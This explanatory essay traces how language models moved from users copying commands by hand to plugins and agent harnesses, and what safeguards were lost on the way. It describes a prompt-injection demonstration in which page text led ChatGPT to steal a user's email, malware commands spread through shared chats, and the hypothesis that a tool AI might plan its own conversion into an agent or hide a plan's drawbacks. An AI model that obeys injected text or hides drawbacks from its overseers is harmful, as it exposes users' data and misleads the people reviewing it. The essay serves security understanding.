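# From copy-paste to tool calling: how language models came to carry out their own instructions

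## What a person does when carrying out a chatbot's instructions

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program that provides a conversational interface to a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns text. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it could only produce text, so it could not run the commands it wrote or send the emails it drafted. Anyone who wanted to run a command had to read the answer, copy the command into another program, run it there and paste the result back into the conversation, a process we will call copy-paste execution.

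Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies handed most of that work to software. Plugins let ChatGPT call outside services, function calling gave developers a standard way to connect a model to their own programs, code execution let models run the code they wrote, and computer use let them click and type on a screen. By 2026, software was also taking over the user's remaining step of approving actions before they ran.

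The early chatbot needed a person to copy and carry out its instructions because it had no other way to act. Nobody intended this as a safety measure, but it protected people in several ways. These are easiest to see by going through an ordinary case step by step.

### A failed build

Suppose a user with a Linux laptop downloads the source code of a small program and tries to build it into something that runs. The build stops with `fatal error: openssl/ssl.h: No such file or directory`. The user copies the last dozen lines of a log several hundred lines long, pastes them into the chatbot and asks what is wrong. A few seconds later, the chatbot replies that the machine lacks the development files for OpenSSL, an encryption library, and that `sudo apt-get install libssl-dev` will install them. It adds that if the build still fails, the user should delete the old results with `rm -rf build`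 and start again.

The user opens a terminal, pastes in the install command and presses Enter. Because `sudo` runs a command with administrator's rights, the laptop asks for a password, and the user types it. The terminal prints `sudo: apt-get: command not found`. The user copies that line back into the chat. `apt-get` belongs to Debian, Ubuntu and related systems, but this laptop runs Fedora, a version of Linux with a different installer, and the dozen pasted lines didn't include that information. The chatbot now suggests `sudo dnf install openssl-devel`. The user runs it and tries the build again, and it works. The user doesn't run the `rm` command, remembering that the build folder also holds a settings file edited by hand the week before. The whole process takes perhaps four minutes, including about twenty seconds when the model is writing.

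The case is invented, but the first sample conversation in OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT is very similar. A user pastes a fragment of Go code and complains that it does not work. ChatGPT asks what the code should do and whether this is all of it. After one more hint from the user, it suggests a possible cause and a line to add. ChatGPT could not run the code itself, and it ends by asking what happens when the user does.

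The line the chatbot proposed would not compile, because one letter of a variable's name is in the wrong case and Go treats that as a different name. Even with the spelling corrected, the line could close a communication channel that the pasted fragment already closes, which would crash the program. These errors had no effect in the conversation, because the line was only text until the user put it into a program.

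### The six checks

Copy-paste execution provides six things by its nature, whether or not anyone wants them: reading, choice, access, input, pace and responsibility.

*Reading* means that a person sees the instruction before it takes effect. The full `apt-get` and `rm` commands were on the screen before anything on the laptop changed. But the person sees only the wording, not the consequences, and `rm -rf build` looks the same whether the folder holds rubbish or a week's work.

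*Choice* means that nothing runs unless the person picks it, and the person can change it first. The user ran the install command and left the deletion alone. Choice is separate from reading. Someone watching commands scroll past can read them without having any choice over whether they run, and someone who pastes a whole block unread still had a choice but did not use it. The most important part is the default, which is that nothing runs if the user walks away.

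The person, not the model, controls *access* by holding the passwords and deciding where a command runs. The user typed the administrator's password into the terminal and never into the chat. A more cautious user might have tried the command on a spare machine first. The model's commands could affect only what this user had access to, and only one command at a time.

The person also controls the model's *input*, because the model sees only what they paste. In the example, the user pasted twelve lines of the log, but not the rest of it, the settings file or their email. A stranger who wanted to slip the model misleading text would have had to get the user to paste it. Seeing so little can also make the model's advice worse. It made the useless `apt-get` suggestion because it didn't know which Linux distribution the user was running.

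The person also limits the pace. Each action takes a few seconds of copying and typing, so mistakes tend to happen one at a time. After seeing `command not found`, the user stopped to think. A person can still ruin a computer with one command, but won't run a thousand commands in an afternoon.

*Responsibility*, finally, means that it is clear who acted. The user pressed Enter, and the commands ran under the user's account. If the settings file had been deleted, it would have been clear that the user deleted it, even if people disagreed about the quality of the advice.

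Reading and choice work as checks only to the extent that the person pays attention, and whether people did is an empirical question. Access, input and pace remain fairly effective even when the person is inattentive. A user who pastes everything without looking still has to type the password, shows the model only a small part of the machine, and works slowly.

### Displaying an action and executing it

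The idea that a powerful AI might be safer if it only advised people is older than chatbots. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group worried about advanced AI. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the passage. His main example was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them for distance and traffic, and displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings to see another, or ignore the recommendation.

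Karnofsky described the difference between a "tool" and an "agent" as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also score well, whereas the agent executes A. *Tools versus agents*, a short restatement of the distinction, gives a deliberately lurid example in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person sees both plans before anything happens.

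(The word is awkward, because programmers now use "tool" for something else: a function, service or device that software lets a model use. Karnofsky's kind of system is "tool AI" from here on, and a plain "tool" is the thing a model uses.)

Karnofsky believed that nearly all software calculates and executes in separate steps, so a programmer could always leave out the execution. He thought safety would come partly from the user's review and partly from the program having no motive to deceive, since a program that only displays its results gains nothing by tricking the reader. He also expected people to review less as they gained experience. Developers might let a tool AI collect more data by itself, and drop particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly proved reliable.

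ChatGPT in 2022 was a poor example of a tool AI in this sense. Karnofsky's tool would list ranked alternatives and their likely consequences. The chatbot in the build example gave a command, a sentence of explanation and a fallback that could have destroyed a file, without a warning. OpenAI said in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that its models usually guessed what a user meant when they should have asked. A person reviewing a command therefore had less information to judge it by than a driver looking at a map.

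Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed in an exchange of emails about how stable such an arrangement would be. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who had helped to build Skype and supported the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky wrote out the imagined system as a few lines of code that go through every possible action, predict and score each outcome, keep the best action, and finish with `report($leading_action)`. Tallinn answered that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program, a main loop that keeps putting questions to the predictor and acting on the answers. Karnofsky granted that this was probably true, but thought there would be little temptation to do it. He gave the example of Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, and said that doing so was neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable person. Tallinn also argued that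 competing groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

Karnofsky and Tallinn were discussing a hypothetical machine with superhuman powers of prediction, so their emails were not a forecast about chatbots. But Tallinn seems to have been right about the loop, which proved short and very tempting to write for language models. By 2016, Karnofsky had become less confident, writing in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that newer machine-learning methods might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool AI, and might make the hoped-for view into the system's reasoning very hard to get. Karnofsky still saw some potential in the tool approach. Others went further. The essayist Gwern, for example, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tool AIs.

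### Model, tool, harness, agent

Tallinn's main loop now exists as ordinary software, which programmers call a harness. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, is a good guide to the vocabulary.

The model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers once and stops, and it has no memory between calls. A tool can be a search engine, a calendar, a database or a terminal. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is only structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The harness is the program around the model that reads the tool call, executes it, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again until the job is done or it reaches a limit. An agent is a model in a harness, using tools repeatedly to reach a goal.

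Hugging Face reports that an agent is commonly described as a model plus a harness, but warns that usage is not settled. Some people reserve "scaffolding" for the model's instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Others, including the makers of the coding agent Claude Code, use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more convenient here. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* similarly describes a language model that can only generate text and a harness that turns the text into action.

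Suppose the failed build is run again with a harness in place of the copying. The user types "fix the build", and the harness passes this to the model. The model produces a terminal tool call containing the `apt-get` command, which the harness executes. The process may stop here, because `sudo` requires a password and nobody is at the keyboard. If the user has set up the laptop so that no password is needed, the harness returns `command not found` to the model. The next tool call reads the file that records the Linux version, and the one after that uses `dnf`. All this could take well under a minute. The tool calls could also include `rm -rf build`, since the model has no memory of the week in which the user edited the settings.

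The model in this second run may be exactly the same as in the first, but everything around it has changed. Whether a person sees a command, or can refuse it, now depends on how somebody configured the harness. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) distinguishes assistants, which respond to specific questions or prompts, from agents, which pursue a goal and direct their own use of tools. A later Anthropic article identified the model, the harness, the tools and the environment as four layers that together determine an agent's behavior. A well-trained model is not enough if a tool permits too much or the environment is poorly secured. In copy-paste execution, one person did the work of the harness, operated the tools, and decided which parts of the environment to describe to the model.

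### Who supplies the goal, the knowledge, the plan and the hands

Karnofsky distinguishes only between calculating and executing. A chatbot's user does more than execute, so a finer division is useful here. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, splits agency into four features. Goals are what an agent is trying to achieve. Situational awareness is the agent's understanding of the parts of the world that bear on those goals. Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that will further the goals, given that understanding and the actions available. Implementation capacity is the ability to act. Somebody who wants a cup of tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, decides to go downstairs and put it on, and has the legs and hands to do it.

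A person usually has capacities such as planning and situational awareness together, but owencb argues that they can be separated and that people often divide them among themselves. A client who describes a problem to a coach and gets a suggested plan borrows some planning capacity and supplies everything else. owencb compares ChatGPT to the coach because it can propose what to do but has no independent view of the user's situation. A doctor who runs tests before prescribing treatment for the patient to carry out at home supplies both situational awareness and the plan.

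The build failure fits the pattern of the coach, with two complications. First, situational awareness was split between general and local knowledge. The model supplied the name of the Ubuntu package that contains the missing OpenSSL file, which the user did not know, and the user knew about Fedora and the settings file. Second, the user shared in the planning by dropping half of the model's plan. The essay treats carrying information between the parts as the glue of any such divided system, and in copy-paste execution a person with a clipboard did this job. While doing this dull work, which looked like the obvious thing to automate, the person was also reading, choosing and holding things back.

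### HustleGPT: execution with very little judgment

On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall publicly tried leaving the choices to the model. He told it that it was HustleGPT, an "entrepreneurial AI" with $100 to turn into as much money as possible, legally and without manual labor. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) gives the full prompt, in which Fall promises, "I will do everything you say," and offers to be the model's liaison with the physical world.

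Fall wanted to "put the robot in charge and act as its servant", according to *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an article on the site of the financial company Mercury. GPT-4 proposed a website called Green Gadget Guru that would earn commissions on eco-friendly products. Fall paid $8.16 for the domain and $29 for hosting, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*. That left $62.84, and GPT-4 assigned $40 of it to Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Fall announced this decision to a fast-growing audience in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *HustleGPT*. When strangers offered to invest, Fall let GPT-4 decide whether to accept, decline or negotiate, and took in $1,378.84 in a day. Fall also asked GPT-4 what to say when CNN requested an interview.

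Fall still exercised some judgment, reworking the logo by hand and drawing on experience to know which questions a new business has to answer. Fall told Mercury that the real magic came from going back and forth with the AI rather than handing it every decision. Unlike in the build failure, though, the model did most of the planning, and Fall carried it out.

| | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
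|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed build, copy-paste execution | User | User has the local facts and pastes some of them; model has general knowledge | Model proposes, user selects | User |
| HustleGPT | Fall, in the prompt | Fall, who reports back; model has general knowledge | GPT-4, with small corrections | Fall |
| Failed build, agent | User | Model, from files and command output | Model | Harness and tools |

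Fall had promised in advance to follow GPT-4's instructions, so reading them first was not much of a check. The other checks remained. None of the $100 could be spent unless Fall entered the payment, and Fall could have broken the promise at any time. GPT-4's only information about the business came from Fall's reports, and its instructions took effect only when Fall carried them out. By late March the site's blog posts were still placeholder text, and visitors could not click through to any products. When Harrison Dupré asked about this in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, Fall described the project as an "AI directed website moving at human speed".

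This is only one case, and an odd one, because a large audience was watching and most of the money came from that audience rather than from anything GPT-4 had planned. Fall said the site had earned $130, which puzzled Harrison Dupré, who had found no affiliate links or advertisements on it. On April 12 Fall announced that other work would take priority over the project, and some months later the site's address returned an error page. Although GPT-4 had come up with the business plan, Fall had taken the money, and The Hustle reports that many followers were angry and accused Fall of grifting.

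## What copying by hand caught and what it cost

Jackson Greathouse Fall had promised to do whatever GPT-4 told him to. Most people who copy a chatbot's answer haven't promised that, so they can leave out mistakes they spot. It is hard to know how often they do, because nobody records the bad commands that users read and ignore. The best evidence comes from programmers, since researchers can give them a task with a known pitfall and inspect the code they submit.

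### Security mistakes in copied code

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours to solve five small programming problems on which it is easy to make a security mistake. Fourteen of them worked without AI. The other 33 could put questions to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, in a separate panel and copy its answers into their own program. Both groups could search the web. The people with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five problems:

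| Problem | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a secret key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the signing problem, Codex often chose code libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant received an insecure answer with a missing line, which made the program stop with an error. The participant worked out which line to add, wrote some tests, and submitted the code after they passed. The participant was careful, but only about whether the code ran. That check doesn't reveal a signature that relies on poor random numbers, because it causes no error and looks like any other signature.

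On every problem, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. Those whose answers were insecure tended to trust Codex more. On the file problem, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, against 1.5 from those with secure answers. About 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything Codex had written, so the people who gave them had mostly reworked its code.

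The experiment is famous, but its evidence is fairly weak. The comparison group had 14 people, so 21% of it is three people. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five problems and adjusted for experience, the p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Codex is also long out of use, and most later experiments have not found that an assistant makes code less secure. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers to build a small web application with user accounts. Some used no AI, some the free version of Google's Gemini and some the paid version. Two researchers checked every submission for five common weaknesses and found no significant difference between the groups. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

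In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professionals do one task with GitHub Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. Copilot helped them produce more working code, but the gain in security was not significant. Although all 44 knew that the researchers would evaluate security, only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realize that their finished code was insecure.

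None of this directly measures how well people check the model's work. Comparing programmers with and without an assistant shows what the assistant adds, but measuring what the programmer adds would require comparing the model's raw answers with the versions people accept. A laboratory experiment with 30 professionals by Oh and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues summarize, comes closer. Participants who used a tool that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code, so they failed to catch at least some of the bad suggestions.

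*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), drawing on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers, suggests a reason. The assistants produced code that seemed to work but left out security measures unless somebody asked for them. Someone reading the code can often spot a wrong line, but has to know the subject already to notice a missing one.

### Invented package names

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. This usually takes a single command, such as `pip install` followed by the package's name. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a package's first upload.

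Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually this does no harm, because the install command fails and the user pastes the error back into the chat, as with `apt-get` on the Fedora laptop. But if a stranger has noticed that models keep inventing the same name and has registered a package under it, the command succeeds and the stranger's code runs on the user's machine. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this practice, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

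Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, had already tried it with a harmless package. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which invented package names came up repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`. A program of that name exists, but it comes in the package `huggingface_hub`, so `pip install huggingface-cli` should have failed. Lanyado uploaded a package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

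*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item on the experiment, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. Automatic scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package to estimate their share. According to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, over 30,000 downloads of the first package were genuine. The false command also appeared in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

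It is unclear how many of these people were following a model's answer. Some may have followed Alibaba's instructions, and others may have guessed the obvious name. But few can have looked at the package before installing it, because it was empty.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often newer models invent package names by repeating a large study of models from 2023 and 2024. In that earlier study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The five included the open model DeepSeek V3.2, so the 21.7% average no longer describes the best open models. The leading commercial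 models had hardly improved, since the best model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59%. Churilov did not let the five models look anything up, and newer models have since replaced them.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' chatbots. Attackers have made little use of this so far. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model had invented. At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

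Looking up a package's name before installing it doesn't always help. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for suspicious package names in the output of coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a user who searched for one of them would have found a real page.

### Harmful commands in shared conversations

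By late 2025, criminals were exploiting the habit of copying commands from chatbot conversations. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok let users publish a conversation at a web address on the company's site. The attacker gets the chatbot to write a guide containing a harmful command, publishes the conversation, and buys an advertisement or manipulates search results so that people find it. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes one such guide, presented as instructions for installing OpenAI's Atlas browser, whose command installed a program that steals passwords.

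On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". One of the top results led to a ChatGPT conversation with numbered steps and an assurance that they would not touch personal data. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user read the conversation, saw nothing alarming and ran the command exactly as given. The command contained a web address in base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. The script at that address prompted the user for the "System Password", checked in the background that it was correct, and used it to take full control of the machine.

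Reading the command was no help here, because the important part was illegible. The password prompt did not protect the user either, who typed the password into malware. Such a prompt protects people only if they can tell which program will receive the password. Copying the command by hand also bypassed Gatekeeper, a macOS feature that checks downloaded applications but not commands pasted into the terminal.

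Similar attacks continued through 2026. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one campaign from April 8 to June 14. The attackers began with fake download pages and moved in May to shared Claude conversations, some posing as Apple support. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but it counted about 2,500 traffic hits, and many of those visitors may never have run the command. Anthropic banned the accounts responsible and disabled the conversations.

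In August, Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reported more such incidents. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a variant that researchers had found by October. Attackers set up a custom chatbot named "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site, and it sent users to a fake security check that told them to run a harmful Windows command.

Attackers had prepared the conversations in advance, so these people were not following a model's answer to their own question. Security companies also hear mainly about the people who fell for the trick, so nobody knows how many others read the command and closed the page. Push Security, another security company, partly blames AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, it argues that these tools have made command-line installation normal for people who lack the experience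 to tell a legitimate command from a malicious one.

Kaspersky suggests that users who receive a command they don't understand paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is dangerous. ChatGPT usually handles this fairly well, and it warned against the command in the fake Atlas guide. The model may be better than the user at recognizing the danger in this kind of command.

### What an answer leaves out

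Karnofsky's tool AI would only display its recommendations, and critics had expected people to stop checking them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the more people use and trust such a system, the less they will check its answers before carrying them out "mindlessly". It also cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's observation that a summary of a plan may omit the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

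Such an omission doesn't require intent to deceive. The chatbot in the failed build recommended `rm -rf build` without a warning because it had no information about the settings file. Similarly, on the encryption problem in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, Codex gave one participant code that encrypted a message correctly but did not return the authentication tag, a short piece of data that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant therefore assumed that the tag was unnecessary and submitted an insecure answer.

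The forum post *Tools want to become agents* takes the worry further. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, possibly the most powerful, so for many goals the best plan would be to turn it into an agent, or to arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice. The plan might not mention this effect, and might even conceal it, depending on how the system's preferences work.

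One commenter objected that a tool AI told to do a limited task and then stop will stop. The reply was that a system can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. This seems logically right, but it assumes a system that is very good at searching through plans, and the chatbots of 2022 were nothing like that. Another commenter raised a more ordinary possibility, that people will make a tool AI more of an agent themselves because each small change seems like a good idea. It's easy to see why the changes to chatbots did.

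### Twenty-five seconds per step

Copying by hand is slow, and a faster model hardly helps. Suppose a job has 40 steps, and each takes 5 seconds of machine work and 25 seconds for a person to copy the command across and the result back. The job takes 20 minutes, nearly 17 of them spent copying.

With an infinitely fast model, the 5 seconds disappear but the 25 remain, so the job takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds, which is only 1.2 times faster. If the model stays the same and software does the copying in negligible time, the job takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which is 6 times faster.

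This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here the machine's share of the time is *p* = 5/30. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the factor approaches 1 / (25/30) = 1.2, which it cannot exceed however much the model improves.

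Gwern's economic argument depends on this law. If a person who oversees a trading program accounts for half of the delay in its decisions, speeding up the program can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. This is a severe disadvantage against competitors who have removed the person, and it grows as models improve. If the machine work in the 40-step job falls from 5 seconds per step to 1, the job takes more than 17 minutes with a person and 40 seconds without, so removing the person now makes it 26 times faster.

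People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs proposed moves and the players picked among them, which still helped a great deal. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern expects people who mostly follow a machine to lose the skill they would need to correct it, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

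Amdahl's law doesn't account for the time lost to mistakes, however. Removing the person from the 40-step job saves 1,000 seconds. If a serious mistake takes ten hours (36,000 seconds) to repair, keeping the person saves time overall if they prevent more than one such mistake in every 36 jobs. A careful user with an unreliable model might well prevent that many, but a user who pastes everything unread won't, nor will a careful one whose model hardly ever makes serious mistakes. Some losses, such as a stolen password, are hard to measure in hours. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

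### Acting in order to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can do anything a tool AI can, because it can always choose to just answer. So with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse. It can often do better, because it can choose what to find out next.

A simple case shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test reveals only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests to find the melting point to within a degree. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so that ten tests are enough. In general, choosing the tests reduces the number needed to reach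 an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

Gwern gives many examples of machine learning systems that do better by choosing their own data or deciding how long to work on a problem. One is the Go program AlphaGo, which first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

The early history of language models is a serious objection to this argument. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got most of its abilities from predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text, and turning it into a chatbot took only a tiny part of the computation. On this view, tools and agents are specialized parts of one system. A large model trained on static data supplies most of the intelligence, and a small addition lets it act where that is useful. Many of Gwern's examples are also actions inside a computer,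 such as picking training data, and a system can do all of those and still give its answer to a person to carry out. Gwern's essay lists an opposing work, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and summarizes it as arguing that tool AIs for narrow domains will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

The reply applies better to GPT-3.5 than to its successors. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score, so acting now contributes more to a model's abilities. But this practice can take place before release, so the finished model doesn't necessarily have to act on a user's computer. The economic argument is harder to answer, because a static model with a thin layer of software that lets it act still saves the 25 seconds, and is still an agent.

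The actions that most help a chatbot user may be simple lookups, such as checking the Linux version in the failed build. Churilov likewise notes that models that can retrieve information might stop inventing package names.

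## Plugins: the chatbot calls outside services

OpenAI began letting ChatGPT look up some information itself on March 23, 2023, eight days after Jackson Greathouse Fall started following GPT-4's instructions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), that a model's text may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". Until then, that process had usually been a person copying and pasting. With plugins, it could be a program that sent the model's request to a company such as Expedia and returned the answer.

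A plugin described an outside service to the model so that the model could call that service. Twelve organizations built the first ones, including the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant booking site OpenTable and Zapier, which links other companies' apps. OpenAI supplied two more, a web browser and a code interpreter that ran the model's programs in isolation. It compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for the model, but some could also take actions for the user.

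### From a description to a request

To make a plugin, a developer needed a service with an API, a set of requests that other programs can send to it. The developer described these requests in a standard format called OpenAPI and added a short file called the manifest. OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list contains a name, a link to the API description, a line about whether users have to sign in, and two descriptions of the plugin. The description for people is "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

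Suppose a user switches this plugin on at the start of a conversation and asks what is left to do today. The steps below follow OpenAI's documentation as developers quoted it in a forum thread, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* The sample request and data come from OpenAI's later *Production notes on GPT Actions*.

1. ChatGPT's software puts a compact description of the plugin into the model's input, with the requests that the service accepts and some examples. The user does not see this message.
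2. The model reads the user's question together with the description and chooses whether to make a call. The user doesn't have to mention the plugin.
3. If the model chooses to make one, it writes out the call, which names the request `getTODOs`.
4. The software sends the request over the internet to the to-do service, which returns `{ "todos": [ "get groceries", "walk the dog" ] }`.
5. The software adds this text to the model's input, and the model tells the user to get groceries and walk the dog.

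The user's only decision in this process was to switch the plugin on. A user could have three plugins active, according to another forum thread, *How are the `ai-plugin.json` and OpenAPI spec converted*. Once a plugin was on, much of what the model read came from the developer, who wrote the hidden description, and from the service, which supplied the data.

Developers also had a stake in how the model used their descriptions. In the first thread, one advised others to "max out the descriptions". In the second, another wondered whether a description could tell the model to use the plugin for every message, but suspected it would not work. OpenAI later told developers not to write descriptions that encouraged ChatGPT to use a service nobody had asked for. Writing such descriptions is closer to advertising than to an attack, but copy-paste execution had no equivalent, because the user could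 see everything that went into the chat.

By convention, programs on the web use GET requests to fetch data, such as a to-do list, and mostly use POST requests to submit data, such as a new item for the list. OpenAI required plugin developers to build in a step where the user confirmed any POST request. It recognized that users should keep some choice over actions, but relied on each plugin's developer to provide it.

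### The limits at launch

OpenAI released plugins gradually, starting with a small number of paying subscribers and developers from a waiting list. It planned to admit more users as it learned what went wrong.

OpenAI's own browser could make only GET requests, so the model could read a page but not fill in a form on it. The browser also ran in a service isolated from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI wrote that the GET limit reduced some safety risks without eliminating them. One remaining risk was that the browser could still send data out, because a web address can carry information to the site that receives it, as it does when somebody types words into a search engine. The limit did not apply to plugins from other companies, which could make the other kinds of requests needed to send a message or make a booking.

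Before the launch, OpenAI had red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to misuse plugins. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. They also found ways to carry out prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI therefore knew of this kind of attack about eight weeks before a researcher demonstrated it in public. The company said it was using the findings to restrict risky behavior and to show users more clearly when a plugin was operating.

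### A web page and an email account

A browsing plugin weakened the input check because it put whole web pages, which anyone could have written, into the model's input without the user pasting anything. An email plugin weakened the access check because it let the model into the user's account. The combination was much worse than either alone, because a model that read a bad page could then follow the page's instructions using the user's email, rather than only give bad advice.

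Security researcher Johann Rehberger first noticed the problem with Expedia's plugin, according to *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace the Red. When a user opened a web page through ChatGPT, it followed instructions in the page's text and searched for flights. The flight search was harmless, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages once the user had given permission.

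In May 2023 Rehberger demonstrated that when a user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, ChatGPT could read the user's latest email and send a summary of it to an outside server. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, identified the two plugins involved as WebPilot, which fetched the page and later sent the summary, and Zapier's plugin, which had access to the email account. WebPilot sent the summary in a request to load another page, so limiting the plugin to GET requests would not necessarily have prevented this.

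Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with authority that an attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using that authority for them. ChatGPT was allowed to read the user's email and whoever wrote the web page was not, but the writer could get ChatGPT to read it for them. Rehberger pointed out that the attacker did not have to own the page and only needed to control some of its text.

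For the same thing to happen in copy-paste execution, the user would have to paste the page into the chat, open their mailbox as the reply instructed, copy a message and send it to a stranger. Some people might do that, since people have typed their passwords into malware on the advice of a shared chat. But they would have several chances to notice something odd, whereas here the only human step was opening the page.

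This was a proof of concept, so it shows what was possible but not how often such thefts happened. Rehberger was also exploring whether an attack could work through a single plugin. That seems plausible for an email plugin, since an inbox is full of text written by other people.

### Confirmation as a condition of approval

Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation, one that ChatGPT could not give in the user's place. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker's text could have included an instruction to open it. The administrator's password in the failed build gave the same kind of protection, because the chatbot could not type it.

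Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for all plugins at once. By default, one plugin's output should not be able to trigger another plugin, and users should see which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive. Rehberger also suggested that users might be able to edit the data first, which would have restored most of the choice they had when copying and pasting.

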